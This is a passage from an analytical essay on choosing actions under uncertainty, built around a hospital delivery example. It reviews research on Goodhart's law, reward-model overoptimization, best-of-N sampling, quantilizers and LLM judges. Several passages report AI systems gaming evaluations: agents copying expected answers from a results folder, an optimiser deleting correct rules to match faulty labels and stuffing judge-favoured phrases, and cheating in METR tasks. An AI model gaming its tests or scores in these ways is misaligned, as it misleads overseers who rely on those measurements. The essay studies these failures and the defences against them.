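| Defaulting | Uses the same sets, and acts only if a project is better than nothing under all of them | 0 |

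The difference between 661 and 670 could be due to chance. Picking at random among all the projects, without learning, earned close to zero.

The defaulting agent never acted in any run. Its starting estimates of each project's average value ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, so it couldn't be certain that any project was better than nothing. Because it never tried one, it got no data that could narrow the range. The free-picking agent was just as unsure at the start, but it got data by acting. By turn 100, it had narrowed its eleven options to fewer than two on average.

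The defaulting agent's zero follows from its rules, so the 300 runs add no evidence on that point. The free-picking agent did as well as the precise one, which is the more informative result. An agent can work without a single best estimate and still learn effectively, provided that it doesn't default to inaction whenever it is unsure.

A second simulation removed the feedback. The agent chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never saw the outcome. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess averaged 0.001, the same as tossing a coin and within the margin of error of zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

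The third model deals with missing variables most directly. An agent can stay in a familiar area and earn 1 per turn, or enter an unfamiliar one where it doesn't know what determines success. Entering once reveals this. With probability p the new area is good and pays 2 per turn from then on. Otherwise the agent loses 50 and goes back. Over T turns, exploring gains T if the area is good. If the area is bad, it loses 51, made up of the 50 and the 1 that the agent would have earned on that turn. Exploring is better when

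p > 51/(T + 51)

Exploring is better if p is above 84 per cent for 10 turns, 34 per cent for 100 and 9 per cent for 500. If the evidence fits any p from 15 to 90 per cent, an agent with at least 290 turns does better by exploring, wherever p falls in that range. So an agent that can't compare two single actions may still be able to compare two long-term policies, even by DiGiovanni's strict rule.

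DiGiovanni raised three objections in the comments. First, he had claimed only that total consequences give people no reason to favour or reject inaction, so other reasons can settle the choice. He had not said that people should default to inaction. Second, the third model reveals everything after a single try, but discovering one new consideration doesn't mean discovering all those that could reverse the verdict. Third, nobody knows T, and if it could be anywhere from 100 to 500 turns, exploring no longer wins across the whole range.

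The size of the loss matters just as much. If a bad first try could lose 200 instead of 50, the threshold for 500 turns rises from 9 to 29 per cent, and the agent again can't tell which policy is better. The hospital could reasonably test a new carrier this way by sending a load of bandages first. It couldn't do so with medicine that patients need tonight, because a failed delivery would harm them. A trial with bandages would also reveal only some of the missing variables, since bandages would arrive in perfect condition even from a depot too warm for medicine.

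### What the system has to know about its own ignorance

To use robust satisficing, the hospital must know which variable it may have estimated wrongly and have some reason to think the estimate is not too far off. Testing across many scenarios uses a plausible range for each variable instead of relying on one estimate. Neither method reveals a variable the hospital has left out, although the people doing the analysis may think of one.

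Heuristics and exploration can allow for a variable that nobody has named, but only through its effects. It would help the hospital to record which past deliveries failed for reasons the system's model didn't include. Suppose 24 of 80 loads that went through refrigerated depots failed in this way, and 4 of 120 loads in insulated boxes. If such a failure makes a load worthless, plan A is worth 90 × 56/80 = 63 and plan D is worth 66 × 116/120 = 63.8. The system now ranks plan D, which uses the boxes, slightly higher, although nothing in its model identifies refrigeration as the reason. The pharmacist could also use the gap between 30 per cent and 3 per cent to decide where to look for the cause.

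The log provides the figure for u that the model couldn't, with a separate figure for each kind of plan. These figures depend on staff noticing the failures and on tonight's dangers being as common as those in the past. The log has no entries for a carrier the hospital has never used, so the system can't put any limit on u in that case unless someone who knows the carrier can suggest one.

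## Whether the system can recognise a good enough response

The hospital can use its log of past failures to estimate how often plans of a given kind go wrong, but the system still has to decide whether a particular plan is good enough. Suppose one plan in twenty is acceptable, and the acceptance test passes 90 per cent of acceptable plans and 10 per cent of unacceptable ones (its *false acceptance rate*). Out of 1,000 random plans, 45 of the 50 acceptable ones pass, as do 95 of the 950 unacceptable ones. Only 45 of the 140 plans that pass, or 32 per cent, are acceptable.

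A system that stops at the first plan to pass therefore has a working plan only 32 per cent of the time, however many plans it draws. More draws produce more plans that pass, but in the same proportion. If p is the share of plans that are acceptable, s the share of acceptable plans that pass and f the false acceptance rate, then

chance that a passing plan is acceptable = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Raising s to 1, so that the test passes every acceptable plan, would increase the share of passed plans that are acceptable to only 34 per cent. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 0.5 per cent raises that share to 90 per cent, because fewer than five unacceptable plans then pass for every 45 acceptable ones. The average search grows from about seven draws to 20, which takes 40 seconds.

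The rarer acceptable plans are, the better the test has to be:

| Acceptable share | Passing plans that work, if f is 10% | Passing plans that work, if f is 0.5% | f needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 15% | 0.01% |

A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is as poor as the first, 1 per cent of bad plans pass both, and 81 per cent of the plans that pass both would work. But if neither test covers refrigeration, a plan that wrongly passes one will probably pass the other too, so the second test adds little.

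### Why a high score overstates a plan's value

The test usually compares a score with a threshold, and the plans that pass tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, the two are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. If a plan scores 2, its true value and its error add up to 2. Both come from the same distribution, so on average each contributes half, and the plan has an expected value of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

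expected value = score × (variance of values) / (variance of values + variance of errors)

If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, a plan that scores 2 is worth only 0.5 on average.

The hospital can allow for this by raising the threshold, but it may have to raise it a lot. Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and a plan needs a true value of at least 1. Half of the plans that score exactly 2 fall short. For a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, a plan must score about 4.3. Only about one plan in 900 scores that high, so the 1,800 draws that fit into an hour would produce about two.

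This inflation is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who call this form regressional and list three others. In the extremal form, the system selects options unlike those used to train the score. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but answers ten times as long may not be. In the causal form, the system selects for a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. If informative answers tend to be long, choosing longer answers may add words but no information. In the adversarial form, the AI system manipulates the score.

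The remedy depends on the form. A higher threshold compensates for ordinary noise, but it makes the extremal form worse by pushing the search further from familiar options. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns against diagnosing the form from symptoms alone, since each form requires evidence of its own mechanism.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

Suppose the hospital knew that a plan's score never differs from its true value by more than ε. Any plan that passed a threshold τ would then have a true value of at least τ − ε. For example, if a plan needs a true value of 70 and the score is never wrong by more than 5 points, a threshold of 75 ensures that every plan that passes is good enough.

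Even choosing the highest-scoring of a million plans would then lose at most 2ε compared with choosing the truly best plan. The chosen plan is worth at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least as high as the best plan's score, which is at least the best plan's true value minus ε. This bound doesn't depend on the number of plans, so it holds however many the system searches.

Developers can rarely establish such a limit for a score that a model has learned from examples. They measure its average error on a sample of ordinary responses, which can hide a very large error on rare ones. In the earlier example, 100 of the million plans used a depot with no refrigeration. Suppose the score is exactly right for every other plan and 90 points too high for those 100. The mean squared error is 90² × 0.0001 = 0.81, and its square root is 0.9 points. A random sample of 1,000 plans would miss all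 100 about nine times in ten. The score would look excellent on ordinary checks, but a system that maximises it would choose one of those 100 plans every time and so make a 90-point error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much an average limit is worth under best-of-N sampling. Since it makes no response more than N times as likely, it can multiply the mean squared error by at most N. Let e be the square root of the mean squared error on ordinary draws, and let true values run from 0 to R. Leaving out constant factors, and provided that N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison rule by at most

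R × C × log(R/e) / N + √(N × e²)

C measures how far the comparison rule favours responses that are rare in the base distribution. If one in twenty responses is acceptable and the rule picks at random from those, C is 20.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good response, but the second term grows because they are also more likely to include one that the score badly overrates. If e is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws it is 1, which is the full length of the scale, so the guarantee is useless.

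Even with the best choice of N, the limit on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to e<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithms, so making the score a thousand times more accurate would lower the limit only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, although it can if the comparison rule never makes any response vastly more likely than the base distribution does. They also note that the number of draws at which results start to get worse may be impossible to know in practice, especially for a single prompt.

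Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw fresh responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.65, and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The method returns the top response 62.5 per cent of the time and the next one 37.5 per cent of the time. A larger β would spread the choice more widely. As with a quantilizer, there is a limit on how many times more likely the method can make any response, and here the designer controls that limit through β. Extra draws therefore don't weaken the guarantee.

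On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall. But the best value of β depends on e and C, and hospital staff may know neither. If they had judged the "true" quality of past plans by arrival time alone, their estimate of e would also leave out every load that arrived warm.

### Why the largest errors matter most

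How much a plan with a very high score is worth on average depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, they become rare extremely fast. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, they are uncommon but still occur, as very large losses do in insurance. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for one plan in 10,000, which it overrates by 10. A plan that scores about 10 is almost certainly overrated, because the chance of a true value near 10 is only around one in 10<sup>23</sup>. It is therefore worth no more on average than a plan picked at random. If the errors were instead normal with the same spread as the true values, a plan with that score would be worth about 5 on average.

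*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this contrast in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. To keep the model from exploiting errors in the scores, developers usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it makes each response than the original model does. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value, but with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while doing no better than the original model.

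The KL penalty fails because it grows slowly with the factor by which a policy raises a response's probability. Suppose a worthless response has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 10,000, while ordinary responses score around zero. A policy that gives this response a probability of 1 per cent raises its average score by 100. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, which is less than that of best-of-2 sampling. The policy makes the response 10,000 times as likely, whereas a quantilizer that picked from the top tenth could make it at most ten times as likely.

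Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is some reassurance about those models. They warn that later sources of reward may behave differently, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice. The hospital's score is an example of the danger, since it is nearly right for almost all plans and disastrously wrong for a few.

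### What happens when systems select by a learned score

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens as responses are selected more and more strongly by an imperfect score. Asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of responses would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, chose responses by the smaller models' scores, and checked how the gold model scored those responses.

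As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-N the gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of β, the part that makes the gain turn down, to extremal errors.

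The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly with N, so the gain also falls slowly. If the gain peaked at 100 draws, the formula implies that losing it all would take about five million. A system that draws somewhat too many responses therefore loses little on average. However, this average does not show rare disasters, which matter to a hospital.

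Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but did not exploit the score's errors more.

The dependence on data has become clearer since then. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with more recent models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold score, and they trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested these on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation,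 compared with 57.1 per cent for growth in direct proportion to the data. Plain logarithmic growth fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, though the square root fitted better for the larger models. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

Their theory explains why more data helps so little. Assume that true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons are available, and that a share p of all responses is relevant to the prompt. The average gain over a choice made without any information on quality is at most

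σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data reveal nothing about the quality of any other response. The most the system can do is find the best of the relevant ones among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number rises. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37 per cent.

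With a few hundred past deliveries, the hospital can therefore justify only a limited amount of selection, and collecting a few hundred more would barely change the limit. The theory is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that nothing learned about one plan applies to any other. In reality, a spoiled load is evidence about every plan that uses the same depot.

Both experiments share two weaknesses. The gold score comes from a model, so neither experiment measured how far selection departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best number of draws for each reward model. A deployed system has no gold score, so it can't detect when its results have started to decline.

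### What the theory of catastrophe proves

Two recent papers argue that a flawed score becomes disastrous when a system is capable enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats this mathematically. A designer gives an agent a proxy for the true reward. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The proxy can reflect what the designer wants, but it contains no further information about the environment.

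They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two benchmarks. The first is the best result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained control network, which falls over and lies there. The second is the best result from pursuing a meaningless goal with great skill, as a superintelligent robot might if its reward function were random. They have in mind environments where the second benchmark is far worse than the first.

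Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. They measure this information in bits, and the amount required sets a minimum size for the data the designer must provide. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable results.

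This is a strong argument against maximising a fixed score in an open-ended environment, but a weaker one about choosing among a million delivery plans, because the agent in the theory fully knows its environment and always finds the maximum. The theory's assumption that ignorance is harmless also fits the hospital badly, since 95 per cent of random plans fail and doing nothing leaves the ward without medicine. But in the hospital too, each improvement in the system's search makes an omission in its score more dangerous, so the test has to improve along with the search.

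Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a broader conclusion by a less formal route. They start from a standard way of dividing up the gap between a trained model and the ideal one for its objective:

total gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best settings, estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the world, and approximation error because no finite model can represent every function. None can be negative, so the gap closes only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective also fails to capture everything developers want. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI systems plausibly meet the conditions for a severe form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising past some point makes results worse and worse. They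 argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "the error is not zero" to "the error will grow disastrous". If the error never exceeds ε, even unlimited search loses at most 2ε, so the argument needs a further premise about the size and location of the errors. Maier and colleagues take that premise from earlier theorems and argue that real systems are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in reward models are some evidence against this claim, but the falling gold scores support it. Gao and colleagues predicted the course of the decline in one experiment, but only because they had a gold score to fit their formula to, so the warning about the turning point still applies to a system without one.

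### When a language model is the judge

Many responses cannot be scored by a formula, so developers ask a language model to judge whether they are good enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways this went wrong over several months of commercial use. Wahi's systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated software quality. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions for these systems, or for the judge, and kept the versions that scored best.

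Some failures came from the judge's own assessment. It rated one program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the program would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert gave the same program 1. Another program silently discarded every error message, and the judge praised this as defensive programming. The judge had found the relevant code but mistaken a fault for a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would not have helped.

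Other failures came from the software around the judge. In one prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software couldn't read the judge's resulting output, so it gave every program a default score of 3. Because human ratings averaged near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the selection process promoted the broken version as the best so far. In another case, a data-processing fault had marked some non-compliant contract clauses as compliant. The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the system's instructions to make its answers match the faulty labels.

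The AI systems also found ways to pass without doing the work. In 2026, one group of Wahi's agents copied the expected answers from a folder of earlier results and passed all 47 contract cases. Without access to the folder, the same system passed 68.1 per cent. In a different case, the optimiser filled the system's explanations with phrases the judge favoured. This raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80 per cent, although the system found defects no more accurately than before. Gao and colleagues had expected no adversarial effects from the models of 2022, which they considered too weak.

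Rewriting the judge's instructions did little to improve its ratings. With the original instructions, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 46.3 per cent of 54 software directories, and agreement stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent through four rounds of revision. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the scoring guide, then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. When the score comes first, the model tends to produce reasons that justify it. This last version had reached 80 per cent agreement on the 15 of these directories used to tune it, so results from a small tuning set can be misleading.

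Wahi's solution keeps the judge but lets fixed rules overrule it. Before the judge sees a proposed change, a program checks that the change is small, that the output format still works and that the new text doesn't tell the system to read files or run commands. If the change also satisfies the judge, the program applies it and keeps it only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. In about 50 rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases, the pass rate had fallen, once from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The rules work best on mechanical faults and don't correct a judge that treats a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term, or one that rejects sound reasoning because the wording is unfamiliar.

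This is one engineer's account of his own systems, based on a single family of models and test sets of 9 to 100 cases. He acknowledges that the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 software directories came from another model, which he had tuned to match human scores. The report is good evidence that these failures occur in real use, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere. Weak measurement is common in the field, however. A review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which Ulurmak and Kurban cite, found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

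### Where a nearly perfect test exists

Mathematics has a much stronger test. A person or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, its false acceptance rate is zero. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct. A system would need 1,000 attempts on average to find a proof that passes, and that proof would be correct. If the test still passed every correct proof but also passed 0.5 per cent of wrong ones, the first proof to pass would be correct only one time in six.

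A proof checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a short statement can have a proof thousands of lines long.

A checker can be this reliable because everything that makes a proof correct is in its text. Whether a delivery plan works depends on the temperature of a refrigerator in a depot, which nobody can learn by studying the plan. Advice to a patient and predictions about a business also depend on facts outside the text. A model that judges such responses can detect contradictions and obvious mistakes, but it can only guess about facts it can't look up.

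Automatic tests can check a software program's output, but they cover only some of the cases the program will meet, and a capable system may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this difficulty in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating and therefore on what it counts as an acceptable result.

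The hospital can make its own task easier to check by measuring the missing facts. A sensor could report the depot's temperature to the system before it chooses a plan. The system could then rule out depots that are already warm, but not one whose refrigeration fails an hour later. A temperature recorder in each box would reveal that failure on arrival. The ward would still be short of medicine, but no patient would receive a spoiled dose, and the hospital would have a reliable record to learn from.

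### How to test the test

The hospital needs to know the test's false acceptance rate before it can rely on the test, and it takes many trials to show that the rate is low. If staff try the test on 600 plans they know to be bad and none passes, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, because at that rate all 600 would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. With 60 bad plans and no passes, they could rule out only rates above about 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent fewer than half of the passing plans would work.

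The kind of bad plan in the sample matters as much as the number. The bad plans that cause trouble are the ones that the system's own search ranks highest, so it would be better to sample plans that the system scored highly and have somebody check them independently by telephoning the depots. Staff could easily invent 600 absurd plans, with vans that leave after they arrive or drivers in two places at once, but any test would reject those. If the hospital later gives the system more time to search, staff should sample and check again, because a longer search reaches plans that the earlier sample didn't include.

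Wahi recommends another check, which he discovered by accident. One of his contract cases required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so no honest analysis could pass it. Agents that copied the answers did pass, which exposed them. He now plants such impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. The hospital could do the same by including a plan that uses a depot it knows has closed. If that plan passes, the test isn't checking what staff think it checks. A failure would show only that the test can detect a closed depot, and it might still miss a warm one.

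## Whether reliability survives repeated decisions

Suppose the hospital improves its test until 99 per cent of the plans that pass are good enough. That may be adequate for one delivery, but the system makes decisions all day. If its errors are independent and each decision is acceptable with probability r, then

chance that all n decisions are acceptable = r<sup>n</sup>

| Reliability per decision | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 500 |
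|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A system that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of making 100 decisions without an error. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires an error rate of no more than about one in 2,000 decisions.

The effect of repeated decisions on reliability depends on whether one error can ruin the whole result. If a system with 99 per cent reliability handles 100 separate deliveries, it spoils one load on average. If it takes 100 steps in a single task and any error ruins the result, it completes the task only 37 per cent of the time.

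Random sampling can stay reliable over repeated decisions if the system makes enough draws. With 59 draws a night, the system has a 95 per cent chance of finding an acceptable plan each night, but only a 49 per cent chance of finding one every night for a fortnight. Increasing the number to 180 draws, which take six minutes, raises the nightly chance to 99.99 per cent. However, extra draws don't make the acceptance test more accurate.

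### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose the hospital sends 100 loads a day and 1 per cent of them spoil. If the failures are independent, no loads spoil on 37 per cent of days. If instead every load goes through one depot that fails on one day in a hundred, no loads spoil on 99 per cent of days, but all 100 spoil on the other 1 per cent. Both arrangements average one spoiled load a day. The hospital could cover a single loss from spare stock but could hardly replace 100 loads at once, so the single depot may be more dangerous even though it has more days without losses.

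*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses the same formula for repeated runs of one task but warns that it is often inaccurate because the runs are related. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one is never more than the number of decisions times the error rate. For 100 decisions, this limit is 5 per cent if the error rate is one in 2,000, but if the rate is one in 100 the limit is 100 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

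### Errors that the system can correct

A system can also do much better than the formula if it catches its errors in time. Suppose each step of a 100-step task goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a check catches 95 per cent of errors without ever rejecting a correct step. The system repeats any step that fails the check. If e is the error rate and c is the share of errors caught, the share of steps that end up wrong is

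e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

The error rate per step is then about 0.05 per cent, so the chance of completing the task without an error rises from 37 to 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that each repeated attempt is independent of the last, but a system whose model omits refrigeration would probably choose the same depot again. The system must also be able to undo the step, which is impossible once a delivery has spoiled.

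An error that persists does far more damage than one that affects only its own step. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps. Its chance of a perfect run is 37 per cent in both cases, but on average it gets 99 steps right if each error affects only its own step, and 63 if it never recovers from its first error.

### Why a limit on each step weakens over a sequence

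Safety limits can compound in the same way as errors. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the system quantilizes at each of n steps, these factors multiply, and a whole sequence can become (1/q)<sup>n</sup> times as likely. With six steps and q = 10 per cent, a sequence can become a million times as likely.

This can happen with the hospital's plans, which involve six choices of ten possibilities each. Suppose the staff pick every possibility equally often, so that they would make any given plan one time in a million. A system that quantilizes each choice at 10 per cent can pick only the highest-scoring possibility each time, so it produces the same plan every night. If a plan's total score is the sum of the scores for its six choices, this is the highest-scoring of all million plans, and the system behaves exactly like a maximiser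 even though it respects its limit at every step.

The millionfold increase applies to harm that occurs only when particular choices combine. A slow route, a late departure and a depot that closes early might each be harmless alone, but together they could leave the medicine in a warm building overnight. If each choice instead carries its own separate risk, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the harms add up, and the total is at most ten times what the staff would cause.

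To keep the factor for a whole six-step plan to ten, the system would have to set q at about 68 per cent for each step. For 100 steps it would need about 98 per cent, which leaves almost no room to improve on the staff. Agents that aim for a target total avoid this problem by revising the target at each step, but they need a correct model of each action's consequences.

### Quantilizing whole plans

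The hospital can also apply the rule once, to whole plans. At q = 10 per cent, a plan the staff would make once in a million times comes up at most once in 100,000, however many steps it contains.

This protection lowers the average score. Suppose the ten possibilities for each choice score from 1 to 10. The staff's plans average 33 points, and quantilizing every step gives the maximum of 60. Quantilizing whole plans at 10 per cent gives about 45. Lowering q to 1 per cent raises the average to about 51, but a disastrous plan can then become 100 times as likely.

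Comparing whole plans is also harder when events can intervene between choices. If one of two things can happen after each choice, a complete plan must specify what to do in every case. Six steps then involve 63 possible decision points, and with ten options at each there are 10<sup>63</sup> complete plans. The system could compare only a sample of them, but it would still have to predict how each sampled plan would turn out.

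*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) is more optimistic about the cost. It studies agents whose reward signals are sometimes false. In one of its examples, a quantilizing agent would probably have to give up only about 20 per cent of its observed reward to have a large range of winning strategies to choose from. The argument relies on spreading the reward over many situations. If a strategy's observed reward comes from n situations, each contributing at least δ/n to the average, and the signal is false in k of them, the average true reward is at least

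(1 − k/n) × δ

With 100 situations, five false signals and δ at 0.8, the agent is guaranteed a reward of at least 0.76. A strategy that gets all its reward from one situation has no such guarantee.

The 2017 paper also suggests that strategies for tampering with the reward signal may be comparatively rare, because they can require very deliberate sequences of actions. Quantilizing whole strategies keeps them rare, but quantilizing step by step could make such a sequence common if each action in it happened to score well.

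### Language models that drift away from a target

All these calculations assume a constant error rate, but a model may behave well at first and get worse as a task goes on. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this with four simple text simulations. Two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each of its aims.

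In one simulation, two models each had to keep a single level near a target. Each unit a model consumed earned it a point and raised the level by one, and the level also changed randomly by between −5 and +3. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, a model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

When the models had two levels to manage, they often pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, but then one rose and finished 227 units too high. In another, it repeatedly raised its consumption by five units, until it was consuming 325 in one step and the level was almost 11,000 above a target of 100.

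A model lost 2,270 points per step when a level was 227 units too high and earned only one point for each unit consumed, so the models weren't exploiting a flaw in the score. They could only bring a level down by consuming nothing and waiting. Both models did this successfully with one level but often failed to with two.

In a third simulation, the model could divide ten units per step between two totals. Each extra unit was worth less as its total grew, and the model lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then put all ten into the first total at every step from the 11th. On the last step, it gained less than one point from this and lost 460 for the imbalance. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved results, but some runs still failed.

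In the fourth simulation, where a food supply grew back after each harvest, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the supply. The researchers suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation.

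In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the study, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that once models flip into such behaviour, they "usually do not recover". These failures therefore resemble the persistent errors above, where a single mistake ruins the rest of the run. The post also reprints the abstract of *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 study by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly off course. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's memory was.

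It is hard to tell from BioBlue how common the drift is. Some runs succeeded throughout, and the paper shows selected failures without aggregate scores. BioBlue explains that averaging would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and affect different aims, but it could have reported how many of the ten runs ended far from the target. Both models are small and date from 2024, and there appears to be no independent replication on models from 2026. The study is a good reason to test long tasks with several aims, but it doesn't show that current systems fail them.

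### How task length affects success

Newer models still succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Requiring success 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent therefore shortens the tasks the model can complete by about four-fifths or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

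The two figures also provide a rough test of whether errors are independent. If the model made fatal errors at a constant rate, an 80 per cent chance of success on a task of 3.1 hours would imply a chance of

0.8<sup>16/3.1</sup> ≈ 32 per cent

on a task of 16 hours. The measured figure is at least 50 per cent, so the model does better on long tasks than independent errors would allow. It may be correcting some of its mistakes. METR's first paper on time horizons, whose abstract Pihlakas and colleagues reprint, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Another possible explanation is that some tasks defeat the model whatever their length, which would lower its success on short tasks without affecting the rest of a long one.

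The hospital needs reliability far above 80 per cent. If the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, the two horizons imply that the model is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less. Two measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, so the true figure could be quite different.

### How often every run succeeds

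An average success rate of 80 per cent could mean that a model fails one run in five on every task, or that it always fails a fifth of the tasks and always completes the rest. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report a success rate based on a single run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability as the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run.

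Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A second model played the customer, and a program checked the final state of the database for wrong, missing or unwanted changes. Four of the models did as follows:

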